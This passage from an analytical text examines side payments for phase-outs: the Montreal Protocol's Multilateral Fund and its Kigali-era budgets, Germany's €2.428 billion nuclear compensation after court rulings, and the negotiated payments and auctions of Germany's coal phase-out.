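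The same double majority applies when all the parties decide the Fund's budget, but they have never used it. When a dispute over committee membership arose in 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that a vote would be the first in the Protocol's history. The habit of consensus favours donors on the size of the budget, because recipients cannot outvote anyone and a government that thinks the figure too high can hold out for a lower one.

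Once the parties have fixed the budget, each industrialised country's share follows the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues, which depends mainly on national income. A donor may spend up to 20 per cent of its contribution through its own aid agency, as Germany and Japan do. This formula deals with part of the free-rider problem described earlier, because countries bargain over one total instead of each deciding what to give, but it does not force them to pay. By May 2023, according to Dreyfus and colleagues, contributions had reached $4.4 billion. The budgets the Multilateral Fund lists up to that year total about $5.3 billion. Part of the gap arises because that total counts money carried over from one period to the next twice, and late or missing payments probably account for some of the rest.

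### What the money bought

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties to the Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover this century. By 2023 the Fund had disbursed $3.6 billion to 144 countries. Dreyfus and colleagues report that it had helped more than 4,500 firms try or adopt new technology, and had trained over 64,000 customs officials and more than 260,000 technicians.

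Dreyfus and colleagues also calculate that the Fund avoided greenhouse gas emissions at seven US cents a tonne, because CFCs and related chemicals warm the climate as well as destroying ozone. They divide $3.6 billion by 51 billion tonnes, which credits the Fund with the whole reduction in the countries it assisted. Some firms there would have switched anyway, as their export customers stopped accepting CFCs and suppliers stopped making them. Firms and governments also spent their own money. Even if the Fund deserved credit for only a tenth of the reduction, the cost would be 70 cents a tonne, still very low. Dreyfus and colleagues were arguing for a larger budget, and their calculation is better evidence that the Fund was cheap than it is for the exact figure.

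Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman gave a more reserved early independent assessment in their 1996 study, *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund: Partial Success Story*. They credited the Fund with helping to draw large developing countries into the treaty and with building expertise inside their governments. They were less satisfied with its delivery, since projects started slowly, some donors paid late, and donors and recipients kept arguing about which costs were incremental. When they wrote, most projects had barely begun, and the first binding limits on developing countries were still years away. The later phase-out removes much of the doubt about delivery, but it does not show whether the money was what brought those countries into the treaty.

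### Money or trade limits

The 1987 treaty also threatened countries that stayed out with trade restrictions. From 1990, Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later bans covered exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both its supplies and its customers. Non-members were exempt only if they showed that they met the treaty's limits anyway.

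In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that these trade limits were central to the treaty's success. A country loses little trade by staying out when there are few members, but it loses more as others join, until joining is the better choice for nearly everyone left. The threat was also believable because, unlike with many sanctions, carrying it out helped the countries that imposed it. Without trade limits, CFC production could have moved to non-members, and the members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer.

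The cases of Taiwan and South Korea support this reading. Both depended on selling electronics and appliances to treaty members. Taiwan could not join the treaty, since most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it could not draw on the Fund. It still phased out CFCs on the industrialised countries' timetable to keep its trade. South Korea joined in 1992 with little prospect of grants, and later went without the Fund's support.

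Trade limits threatened India less because it made its own CFCs and sold most of its refrigerators at home. The dates are also consistent with money playing a role. India and China had known about the trade limits since 1987 and had still not joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1990, and both joined within two years of the promise of a fund. But the bans were only beginning to take effect in 1990 and more countries were joining, so the threat from trade limits was growing while the fund was on offer. We cannot tell from the dates alone how much each influenced the two countries.

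Trade limits and payments can both help explain why developing countries joined, because each made the other easier to use. If complying would cost a country 10 and staying out would cost it 6 in lost trade, it will join for any payment above 4. Without the trade limits it would want 10, and if staying out cost 12 it would join for nothing. On this view, the Fund was affordable partly because the trade limits had made staying out worse for every country. The Fund in turn made it easier to threaten poor countries with a trade ban, since the threat looks much less coercive when it comes with an offer to pay the costs of complying. The evidence suggests that the threat alone was not enough for big producers with large home markets, though it may well have been enough for small importers.

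The Kigali Amendment, agreed in Rwanda in October 2016, offers a partial test. It extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment has its own ban on trade with countries that refuse it, but the ban does not start until 2033. By November 2026, allAfrica reports, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified. Many did so more than a decade before any sanction could apply, which suggests that money, habit and the expectation of future bans mattered more than immediate pressure. The 22 that had not ratified included Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Qatar, oil and gas exporters with hot climates and a strong interest in air conditioning, where one would expect the grants to matter least.

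The parties also restrict trade with members that break the rules. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first such suspension for those chemicals.

### Kigali and the three-year promise

The phase-down of HFCs changed how much the Fund has to pay. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the timetable. Industrialised countries started cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2036. Most Article 5 countries froze their consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India and the Gulf states, starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. The extra years given to Article 5 countries are also a side payment, but they cost donors no cash.

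The Fund has approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per plan. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fall began in 2023 in the Article 5 countries, a year before their freeze took effect, so the funding can't be the whole reason.

The parties renew the Fund's budget every three years. Every budget from 1994–1996 to 2021–2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, so inflation steadily reduced the budget's real value. With HFC cuts approaching, the parties agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–2026.

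For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel, TEAP, first estimated the need at $1.28 to $1.76 billion. A task force with members from donor and recipient countries, including India, China, Britain and the United States, wrote TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). One member, Gabrielle Dreyfus, had argued for an ambitious budget in 2023. By November the panel had lowered its estimate to $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a budget close to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

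The parties met in Kigali again that month and settled on $695 million, 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of it is new money. The other $335 million is unspent money from the Fund's earlier budgets.

Carry-over builds up when projects run late and their instalments go unpaid, when projects cost less than estimated, and when penalties are imposed. Before the 2024–2026 budget, Dreyfus and colleagues expected about $300 million of carry-over, mostly from China's reduced funding and delays during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the previous budget, it was only $65 million out of $540 million.

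Donors see a large carry-over as proof that the expert panel asks for too much. At the working session in July 2026, New Zealand and the United States complained that overestimates lead to large carry-overs, and Australia and the United States argued that the last budget had far exceeded what recipients needed. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume. The panel confirmed that it had calculated the required cuts from each country's baseline, the level the treaty uses to set its limits. Where consumption is already below the baseline, this method includes the cost of cuts that have already been partly made. The panel also agreed that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 more developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their needs were growing and that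 the budget should match the panel's figures.

The donors have a fair point about the estimate. If the whole $335 million is left over from the $965 million, the Fund used about $630 million in three years, slightly less than $695 million. But spending can be slow even when need is high, because small governments may lack the staff to run projects or newly approved plans may not have reached their expensive stage. The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as ensuring continued and adequate support, while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs.

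The drop in new money is harder to dismiss. Donors contributed $475 million for 2021 to 2023. In 1994 they approved $455 million, which Dreyfus and colleagues value at close to $1 billion in 2023 prices. By that estimate, the new contributions for 2027 to 2029 are worth little more than a third of those of 1994. The carry-over can fill the gap only once, and if the Fund spends it, donors will have to find nearly twice as much new money in 2029 just to keep the budget level, when the panel expects needs of $1.1 to $1.3 billion for the following three years.

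Recipients have committed themselves for much longer than donors have. A country that must cut its HFCs by 80 per cent in 2045 depends on six budgets after the current one, and nobody has promised any of them. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked the Kigali meeting for "adequate and predictable" funding, but funding set three years at a time cannot be predictable.

The Fund pays in stages, which limits the risk to each side. A factory that has converted has usually received most of its grant, and a country that has not yet made a cut can still use it to bargain. If the money runs short, countries will probably make their cuts late. The first test comes soon, since most Article 5 countries must cut HFCs by 10 per cent in 2029 and end nearly all their use of HCFCs by January 2030. A government that misses either date can cite the $695 million and invoke the clause that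 India and its allies won in London.

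## Payment ordered by a court: Germany's nuclear phase-out

India and China could stay out of the Montreal Protocol until the terms suited them, but the owners of Germany's nuclear power stations could only sue when parliament decided in 2011 that the stations must close. Ten years later the government agreed to pay four of the owners €2.428 billion. The payment stemmed from two promises by earlier governments about how long the stations could run, which the country's highest court treated very differently.

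### Two promises about running time

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated the first phase-out with the operators, and parliament enacted it in April 2002. The law gave each power station a fixed volume of electricity that it could generate from January 2000, and the station had to shut when it had used up that volume rather than on a set date. Fehling and Overkamp explain in *BVerfG, Urt. v. 6.12.2016* that the volumes assumed a working life of 32 years, which the government considered long enough for the owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. An owner could move unused volume from an older station to a newer one. The allocations totalled about 2,620 terawatt-hours (TWh), equal to 262 years of output from a large reactor generating 10 TWh a year.

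This was a side payment in kind, with no money involved. The operators accepted an end to licences that had no time limit, and in return the government guaranteed the volumes and undisturbed operation until those volumes were used up. RWE, one of the operators, also received a volume for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had already closed permanently. In exchange, it dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and an application for a new licence.

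The second promise came from a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, which wanted to keep nuclear power until renewable energy could replace it. In December 2010 a new law allowed the stations to generate a further 1,804 TWh, almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowance. This extended their operation by an average of 12 years.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt at Fukushima in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear power. In August a new law cancelled the extra 1,804 TWh and, for the first time, gave every station a closing date. Eight reactors immediately lost the right to generate, and the other nine had to close in stages by the end of 2022.

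### Why the closure was not an expropriation

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the 2011 law violated their right to property. The fourth operator, EnBW, did not. Public bodies in Baden-Württemberg own most of it, and the Court does not hear such complaints from companies that the German state controls. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, but the Court made an exception for it, mainly because European Union law protects its right to do business in Germany and it had no other way to challenge a statute.

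Germany's constitution distinguishes between taking property and limiting it. The state may expropriate an owner only under a law that provides compensation. Parliament may also set the "content and limits" of property, and owners usually have to bear such limits without payment. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the judges held that an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property, for itself or for somebody else. If a town takes the paint factory's land to build a school, it expropriates the owner. If it bans the solvent and the factory becomes worthless, it does not, because the town has acquired nothing. The 2011 law left the companies in possession of their reactors, so it only limited their property. (Courts in the United States draw this line differently.)

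The companies had argued that taking away years of use was a partial expropriation. The Court ruled that a restriction on use remains a restriction even if it destroys nearly all of the property's value. Its main reason was that German law now protects many things as property, including shares, patents and a tenant's right to a home, and parliament would lose the room it needs to adjust those rights to the public interest if every adjustment counted as an expropriation. The Court also refused to treat the operating licences as property, because the companies had not earned these permits by their own efforts, and it held that the constitution does not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit.

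A limit on property must still be proportionate. When parliament takes away a specific benefit without acquiring it, it must examine with particular care whether the limit would be unfair without a payment. The Court described such payments as exceptional, and it gave parliament especially wide freedom over nuclear power because the risks are extreme and waste disposal remains unsolved. The companies had called the law irrational because Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The Court disagreed, holding that parliament may respond to a change in how much risk the public will accept if the technology is this dangerous and the public interest is weighty enough.

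An owner cannot accept a disproportionate law and then claim compensation from the government, but has to challenge the law itself. Here, though, the Court let the closing dates stand and told parliament to fix the gaps in the law by June 2018. The companies therefore had a claim to money but could not block the closures.

### Why some losses still had to be paid

The extra volumes of 2010 were by far the largest loss, and the companies got nothing for them. The Court reasoned that they had done nothing to earn those volumes. The government had granted them for reasons of energy policy, and the grant made up for no earlier loss. It had also lasted less than eight months, too short a time for the companies to rebuild their business around it. At the price that the government later paid for other unused volumes, 1,804 TWh would have cost about €60 billion. (The true value was lower, because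 much of that electricity would have come decades later.)

The volumes of 2002 had stronger protection because they were part of a bargain. They compensated the companies for losing the unlimited use of power stations that they had paid for, and the government had told them to plan on that basis. The Court held that parliament may withdraw such a transitional arrangement early only if keeping it would seriously harm the public. Two companies could no longer use theirs:

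- Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh that its own reactors could not generate by their closing dates, roughly 30 per cent of its 2002 allocation.
- RWE would be left with between 36 and 42 TWh, only 5 to 6 per cent of its allocation but still about four years' output from one reactor.

E.ON, by contrast, had time to generate 35 TWh more than its allocation, and EnBW at least 9 TWh more. Vattenfall's problem came mostly from Krümmel, a reactor near Hamburg that it owned jointly with E.ON. The 2011 law closed it after 27 years, although other reactors got about 32, and the government gave the Court no safety reason specific to Krümmel. The reactor had stood idle for long periods before 2011, but the Court did not hold this against Vattenfall, because the 2002 law had set no deadline for using the volumes. Selling them was not a fair alternative, because only E.ON and EnBW could use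 them and could therefore largely dictate the price.

Letting RWE and Vattenfall generate all the electricity still allotted to them would have added only eight and a half reactor-years to a programme of 262. The Court weighed this against the burden on the two companies and found the burden unreasonable.

The other loss was money that companies had spent because they were counting on the extension. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the extension on 28 October 2010, and the moratorium followed on 16 March 2011. The Court held that investments made between the two dates deserved protection. Companies that invested before the vote had done so at their own risk, and after the moratorium they could no longer rely on the extension. RWE argued, for example, that without the extension it would have shut its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 and spent nothing more on it.

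This kind of compensation is much smaller than forgone profit. If an operator spent €20 million refitting a reactor and expected €300 million in profit from the extra years of operation, a claim based on reliance would cover only the €20 million. This is because the government encouraged the spending but never owed the operator the profit.

Parliament could make up for the unusable volumes by letting some reactors run longer, ensuring that companies could sell their volumes on reasonable terms, or paying compensation. Compensation had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of the volumes. The Federal Constitutional Court also ordered the state to refund a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's legal costs and a quarter of E.ON's, which roughly reflects how much of the case each had won.

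### The waste fund

While the complaints were before the Court, the government and the operators were settling who would pay for the nuclear waste. The law already required the operators to pay for it and for dismantling their reactors, as the economist Bontrup pointed out in an expert statement to parliament in 2016. But Germany had no final repository, and nobody knew what one would cost. Bontrup also noted that the operators were in economic difficulty, which he blamed on their own decisions. A duty to pay for a repository in several decades is worth little if the company has failed by then.

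Bundesrepublik Deutschland's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* is the contract between the federal government, the four large nuclear operators and Munich's municipal utility. In 2017 the companies paid about €24 billion in advance into a state fund, and the state took over the storage and final disposal of the waste. The companies still had to dismantle their reactors and package the waste. Roughly €6 billion of the payment was a risk premium, which freed them from paying more if disposal costs more than expected.

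In this deal the companies paid the state, and in return their unlimited liability became a fixed sum. Taxpayers will cover any shortfall in the fund, and it will take decades to find out whether €6 billion was enough for that risk. The deal also ended several smaller lawsuits, but the dispute over the 2011 closures continued.

### The law that never took effect

Parliament responded to the judgment with an amendment dated 10 July 2018, ten days after the Court's deadline. Companies could claim money for electricity volumes they could no longer use, but only after trying to sell them on adequate terms. The law also capped claims. Vattenfall could claim for at most two thirds of the volume at its Brunsbüttel reactor and half at Krümmel, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021). These fractions matched Vattenfall's ownership shares, and E.ON owned the rest. The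 companies would not learn the exact sums until 2023.

Vattenfall went to the Federal Constitutional Court again, to challenge the amendment, and won. The amendment was to take effect once the European Commission approved it under the EU's rules on state subsidies, or gave a "binding" notice that no approval was necessary. The Commission's competition department sent only an informal letter, which was not binding under the department's own rules, but the German environment ministry then announced that the law was in force. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the Court held that the condition had never been met and that the law had therefore never taken effect. Germany could easily have avoided this. The waste law contained the same condition, and the government had met it by formally notifying the Commission and obtaining a decision in June 2017.

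The Federal Constitutional Court added that putting the same text into force would not have been enough. Its press release, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), explains that under the duty to sell, Vattenfall could not know in advance which offers it had to take. If E.ON offered a low price, Vattenfall could accept and be stuck with that price, or refuse and get nothing if an official later decided that the offer was adequate. The Court said the state may refuse to pay an owner who turned down a reasonable sale, but only on terms that the owner can foresee. The caps were also too vague to rule out that they would cut Vattenfall's claim twice, as the company feared.

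The delay was expensive for the government. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that the government had expected to pay up to €1 billion under the 2018 rules, less than half of what it agreed to in 2021. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the government may have assumed in the earlier estimate that E.ON would pay for much of the volume.

### How the four sums arose

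The government and the companies announced a settlement in March 2021 and signed a contract on 25 March. Parliament put it into effect through another amendment. The contract, published by the Deutscher Bundestag as *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), set a price of €33.22 for every megawatt-hour that RWE and Vattenfall could not generate, or €33.22 million per TWh.

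RWE received €860 million for the 25.9 TWh left over from Mülheim-Kärlich, at €33.22 per MWh, and another €20 million for devalued investments.

Vattenfall's compensation depended on its shares in two reactors. It owned half of Krümmel, which had 88.2 TWh of its generation allowance left in 2011, and two thirds of Brunsbüttel, which had 11 TWh left. Vattenfall's share of the two allowances was about 51.5 TWh. Of this, 3.1 TWh went to Brokdorf, a reactor still running that it owned jointly with E.ON. E.ON bought 13 TWh for its own reactors at €13.92 a megawatt-hour, and the government paid Vattenfall another €19.30 a megawatt-hour to bring the total to €33.22. For the remaining 35.4 TWh, the government paid the full €33.22.

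| Company | Unusable electricity (€ million) | Devalued investments (€ million) | Total from the government (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,174.5 (35.4 TWh at €33.22) and 250.9 (13 TWh at €19.30) | none | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 (25.9 TWh at €33.22) | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | none | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | none | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Vattenfall received €1.606 billion in all, including €181 million from E.ON, according to the environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. EnBW received the largest sum for investments, although it had never gone to the Constitutional Court.

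The price of €33.22 is hard to check. The government had not published its calculation by May 2021, and outsiders could not see the companies' accounts. The contract bases the price on market conditions at the time and includes in it any interest since August 2011 and any tax. *Überschlägige Abschätzung Ausgleichszahlung* (Irrek, 2021) put it at €23.25 after 30 per cent tax and tried to estimate whether it was justified. Under the 2018 rules, Vattenfall and E.ON had agreed on €27.83 for some of the volumes. Vattenfall later told the ministry that this price had never been adequate, because E.ON had used its position as the main buyer to set it.

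In the 2021 talks, E.ON would not pay more than €13.92, half the earlier price. The government's top-up settled the dispute, but it meant that taxpayers bore the cost of E.ON's strong bargaining position. Besides its €42.5 million, E.ON gained free use of its own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel volumes, and the company that ran Krümmel had to refund what E.ON had paid since 2019 for such volumes for its reactors.

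In a separate case, the Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel in April 2017 and ordered refunds to the operators, according to Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that represented E.ON against the phase-out. The refunds came to more than €6 billion, over twice the settlement.

### Vattenfall's arbitration and what the companies gave up

Unlike the German companies, Vattenfall could also take Germany to international arbitration, because it was a Swedish investor and the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 gives foreign energy investors that right. It filed its case in 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group, and reportedly claimed about €4.7 billion. The arbitrators could not reopen the Krümmel plant, but they could have awarded more compensation than the German court required.

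Both sides had reasons to avoid a ruling. Germany risked having to pay several billion euros. Vattenfall might have won an award that no court in the EU would enforce, if Germany was right that EU law forbids an investor from one member state to bring such a case against another. The contract records that the companies disagreed with Germany on this point, and it leaves the question open. In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with Germany's view in a different case, which would soon have weakened Vattenfall's bargaining position.

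The arbitration's value to Vattenfall is difficult to determine. RWE had no such case and received the same €33.22, so Vattenfall got no visible premium. Vattenfall's case may still have raised the price for both companies.

In return for the money, the companies agreed to end the arbitration and every other case about the 2011 law, including suits between Vattenfall and E.ON. They gave up all related claims, known or unknown, under German, European or international law. They also promised not to challenge the new amendment, support anyone else's challenge to it or start another arbitration over it, and to hold their subsidiaries to the same terms. The government did not have to pay until a company had filed the papers to end its cases. If a company broke these promises later, it had to return the whole sum with interest. (The companies kept the right to sue over taxes and ordinary nuclear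 regulation.)

The contract also dealt with the mistake of 2018. If the European Commission objected to the payments, the parties would renegotiate them and the companies might have to repay some of the money, but the rest of the contract would remain in force.

The companies made no new commitment to close plants, because the closures had been law since 2011. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* reports that the government said at the time that the agreement had no consequences for the phase-out. It also reports that the environment minister, Svenja Schulze, stressed that the agreement ended the disputes for much less than the companies had first demanded. In the terms of the chemical plant, the government's chance of imposing closure was already 1, and the two sides were bargaining only over *C*, the compensation, and the cost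 of continuing the dispute. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, also welcomed an end to "costly and time-consuming disputes", as quoted by World Nuclear News.

The settlement did not make the closing dates final. When Russian gas supplies collapsed in 2022, parliament let the last three reactors run until April 2023. The operators had agreed to the phase-out two decades earlier in exchange for the electricity volumes allotted to them in 2002, and most of the €2.428 billion compensated them for the breach of that agreement. For lignite power stations, the government wrote the compensation into the closure law from the start.

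## Payment by contract and auction: Germany's coal phase-out

Coal supplied 28 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2019, and about two-thirds of that came from lignite. In 2018, lignite-fired power stations emitted 131 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), roughly 40 per cent of the energy sector's total. The government bargained over the coal phase-out before parliament legislated, which it had not done for nuclear power.

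### The coal commission

On 6 June 2018 the German government appointed a Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, usually called the coal commission, to secure a social consensus on energy and climate policy. Its members represented a broad range of political, economic and social groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) on the payments to RWE. The coal commission presented its proposals in January 2019.

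Coal-fired generation would end by 2038 at the latest. The government would negotiate closures with the lignite operators and hold auctions to encourage owners of hard-coal and small lignite stations to close them early. The package also had to keep electricity secure and affordable and protect the prospects of workers in the coal regions. Around 7,500 jobs at RWE's lignite subsidiary alone depended on the fuel.

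The Multilateral Fund's grants mostly left out workers, but part of Germany's payment to LEAG, the main operator in eastern Germany, supports employees whose pension or new wage is lower than their old income. Another part pays for restoring mined land in Brandenburg and Saxony.

Germany told the European Commission that it had considered three alternatives. The first was to rely on the EU's emissions trading system, which makes power stations hand in an allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit. That would have cut emissions somewhere in Europe but not necessarily in Germany. The second was a national minimum price for CO2, which would have raised costs for industry and, if set too high, could have closed many stations at once. Under either option, the owners rather than the government would have decided which stations closed and when. The third was to close the stations by law without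 payment, which Germany rejected as a stronger interference with the owners' property.

The closure law of August 2020 limited coal-fired capacity to 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2022, 17 GW in April 2030 and zero at the end of 2038. It split the first limit equally between hard coal and lignite, and the second almost equally.

### Auctions for hard coal

Hard-coal stations can import their fuel from as far away as Australia, so one can close without leaving a neighbouring mine with no customer. That made them suitable for an auction. The law provided for a reverse auction every year from 2020 to 2026, and for the compulsory closure, without payment, of stations still running afterwards. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), which opened its review of the lignite payments, dates the compulsory closures from 2024, so they would overlap with the last three auctions.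 The Commission's later decision dates them from 2027.

As with the chemical plant, the threat of closure reduces what owners can demand. Here closure is certain and brings no compensation, so an owner who refuses to sell gains only the profit from the years before the compulsory date. Suppose a station earns €8 million a year and would have to close in 2030. Ignoring interest, its owner should want at least €80 million to close in 2020 but only €32 million to close in 2026. An owner who waits gets a smaller payment but keeps the profits earned in the meantime. The threat works only if owners believe that a later parliament will carry it out.

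Small lignite stations, up to 150 megawatts, could bid in the same auctions, and their compulsory closures would start only in 2030. Germany had about 45 of them, mostly run by industrial firms for their own electricity and heat.

An auction can also buy closures that would have happened anyway. In *Einordnung der geplanten Entschädigungszahlungen für die Stilllegungen deutscher Braunkohlekraftwerke*, a June 2020 study for the environmental research body Öko-Institut, Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch noted that cheap gas and more expensive emission allowances had put pressure on hard coal before lignite. Competition keeps the price low, but the government still pays for closures it could have had for nothing. The phase-out also allowed a new hard-coal station, Datteln 4, and the study's projections include extra closures elsewhere to offset it.

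The European Commission cleared the auctions in November 2020, less than four months after the law. Its review of the negotiated lignite payments took three years for RWE and almost five for LEAG. Competing bids give reviewers a price to rely on, but for the negotiated sums they had to check the government's calculation.

### Contracts for lignite

Lignite contains so little energy per tonne that transporting it far is uneconomic, so power stations stand close to the mines. In the Rhineland, RWE owns both. Closing a station changes how much the mine has to dig, and mine plans run for decades. RWE and LEAG together controlled 90 per cent of Germany's lignite capacity, so an auction would have had only two serious bidders, each of which knew that the government needed it to sell.

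The government negotiated instead. The law promised RWE €2.6 billion for its stations in the Rhineland and LEAG €1.75 billion for those in Lusatia, the mining region on the Polish border. Each company would receive its money in 15 equal annual instalments, starting in the year its first unit closed or went on standby. In February 2021 the government and the operators signed a contract setting out the terms. The table gives the capacity of the two companies' units in GW, grouped by closure date.

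| Closure date | RWE, 2021 contract | RWE, after its 2022 deal | LEAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2023–2027 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2028–2030 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2036–2038 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.0 |

Three of the units spend one to four years on standby before closing permanently, and their owners receive a separate payment for that period.

In return, the operators gave up their right to challenge the closures or the compensation. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), which later revised the contract terms for LEAG, LEAG's current owners also promise not to bring a constitutional complaint, support anyone else's challenge or argue that the law is invalid. An owner who breaks the promise must reimburse what the federal and state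 governments spend on outside lawyers and experts. The waivers mattered because LEAG's shareholders had argued that the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall had used against the nuclear phase-out, would have entitled the operators to compensation.

The contract made payment conditional on the European Commission's approval. RWE closed six units with a combined capacity of 1.6 GW between 2020 and 2022, before it received any money.

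### Two calculations of forgone profit

Germany had to show that the payments did not exceed what the companies lost. Its consultants modelled the electricity market with and without the closure law and added up the differences in profit. They converted these amounts to present value at a rate of 7.5 per cent a year, so €1 due in ten years counted as about 49 cents today.

| Present value, € billion | RWE | LEAG |
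|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1.337 | 0.565 |
| Forgone profit, all units | 1.525 | 1.291 |
| Forgone profit, without units closing after 2030 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The second row supports the payments, but the third does not. The law provided compensation for closures up to the end of 2029, and Matthes and colleagues describe later closures as uncompensated. On that basis, RWE would receive about twice what it lost.

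The European Commission doubted the larger figures too. They depended on the assumptions that some units would otherwise have run until 2061 and that RWE's stations would have operated for 48 to 70 years. The price forecasts for fuel and allowances came from 2018, and Germany had supplied no test of how much the result would change if they were wrong. LEAG's forgone profits also included income from two mining areas it had no permission to dig, and without that income they no longer exceeded its payment.

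In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE, which covered nine units that had closed or would close by March 2025. It counted profit for at most three years after a unit closed, and none after the end of 2026. Prices came from the futures market, where companies trade electricity and allowances for delivery in later years. For a unit that had already closed, Germany used the average price in the two weeks before closure. For the others, it used prices from late October and early November 2022. The new calculation also included the fixed costs of mining, which the first version had left out, and slightly lowered the electricity price because more stations would have been running without the law.

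For eight of the nine units, the forgone profit came to €2.2 billion in present value, compared with €1.7 billion for the payment. The payment's present value had risen because of a faster schedule and a later base year. The European Commission refused to count profits from 2026, because that year was too far ahead for RWE to have sold its electricity by late 2022. This reduced the forgone profit by €131 million, which still left it above €1.7 billion.

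Most of the change came from the market. The next table gives a rough estimate for a unit that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity. It uses each year's average prices and the mining costs from the new calculation, and leaves out the power station's staff and maintenance costs.

| € per megawatt-hour | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 30.5 | 96.8 | 235.4 |
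| Mining | −15.5 | −15.5 | −15.5 |
| Allowances | −25.1 | −53.1 | −81.2 |
| Left over | −10.1 | 28.2 | 138.7 |

For a unit that generates 2 million megawatt-hours a year, the difference between 2020 and 2022 is almost €300 million a year. RWE sells much of its electricity up to three years ahead, so its profit would have changed less. Still, only one of the nine units had no forgone profit, the one that closed in December 2020. The government had fixed the sum in 2020 and justified it with prices from 2021 and 2022, after Russia had cut gas supplies and invaded Ukraine.

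### Why the European Commission accepted the payment

RWE argued that the money was compensation for damage to its property and therefore not a subsidy, which would have left the European Commission no say over the amount. The Commission rejected this argument in December 2023 and found that German law would have required no payment at all. Fourteen of RWE's 16 units would have been fully written off in its accounts by their closing dates. The other two, which opened in 2012, would have a combined book value of about €570 million in March 2030, but RWE should have known when it opened them that they might not run for long, and it had seven and a half years' notice. The Commission also rejected the comparison with nuclear power, because no law had guaranteed the lignite operators a volume of electricity to generate.

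The payment was therefore a subsidy, but EU rules allow subsidies for closing profitable coal plants early if they are necessary, well chosen and no larger than needed. The rules let governments pay for forgone profit and don't limit the share they may cover.

The European Commission counted the operators' agreement in favour of the payment. It accepted Germany's view that the negotiated solution was socially acceptable and legally secure. An order to close without payment would in all likelihood have destroyed the basis for an agreed phase-out and could have put the 2030 and 2045 climate targets at risk. The operators' waiver also assured the state that they would not challenge the law, which the law alone could not have done. A firm timetable would also encourage others to invest in replacement power stations. The Commission thus treated a beneficiary's consent as worth paying for even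 when the beneficiary had no legal right to payment.

The European Commission's test of the amount did not follow from this reasoning, because it compared the payment with RWE's loss rather than with what RWE could have expected without an agreement. On the Commission's own reading of the law, a court would have awarded RWE nothing, or at most a sum related to the €570 million. If RWE stood to lose €2.2 billion and a court would have awarded it €570 million, the lowest payment it would have accepted would have been as high as €1.7 billion only if the government's chance of imposing closure was no more than about 30 per cent. Counting profits after 2026 would raise that percentage, but the chance would still have to be well below 100 per cent.

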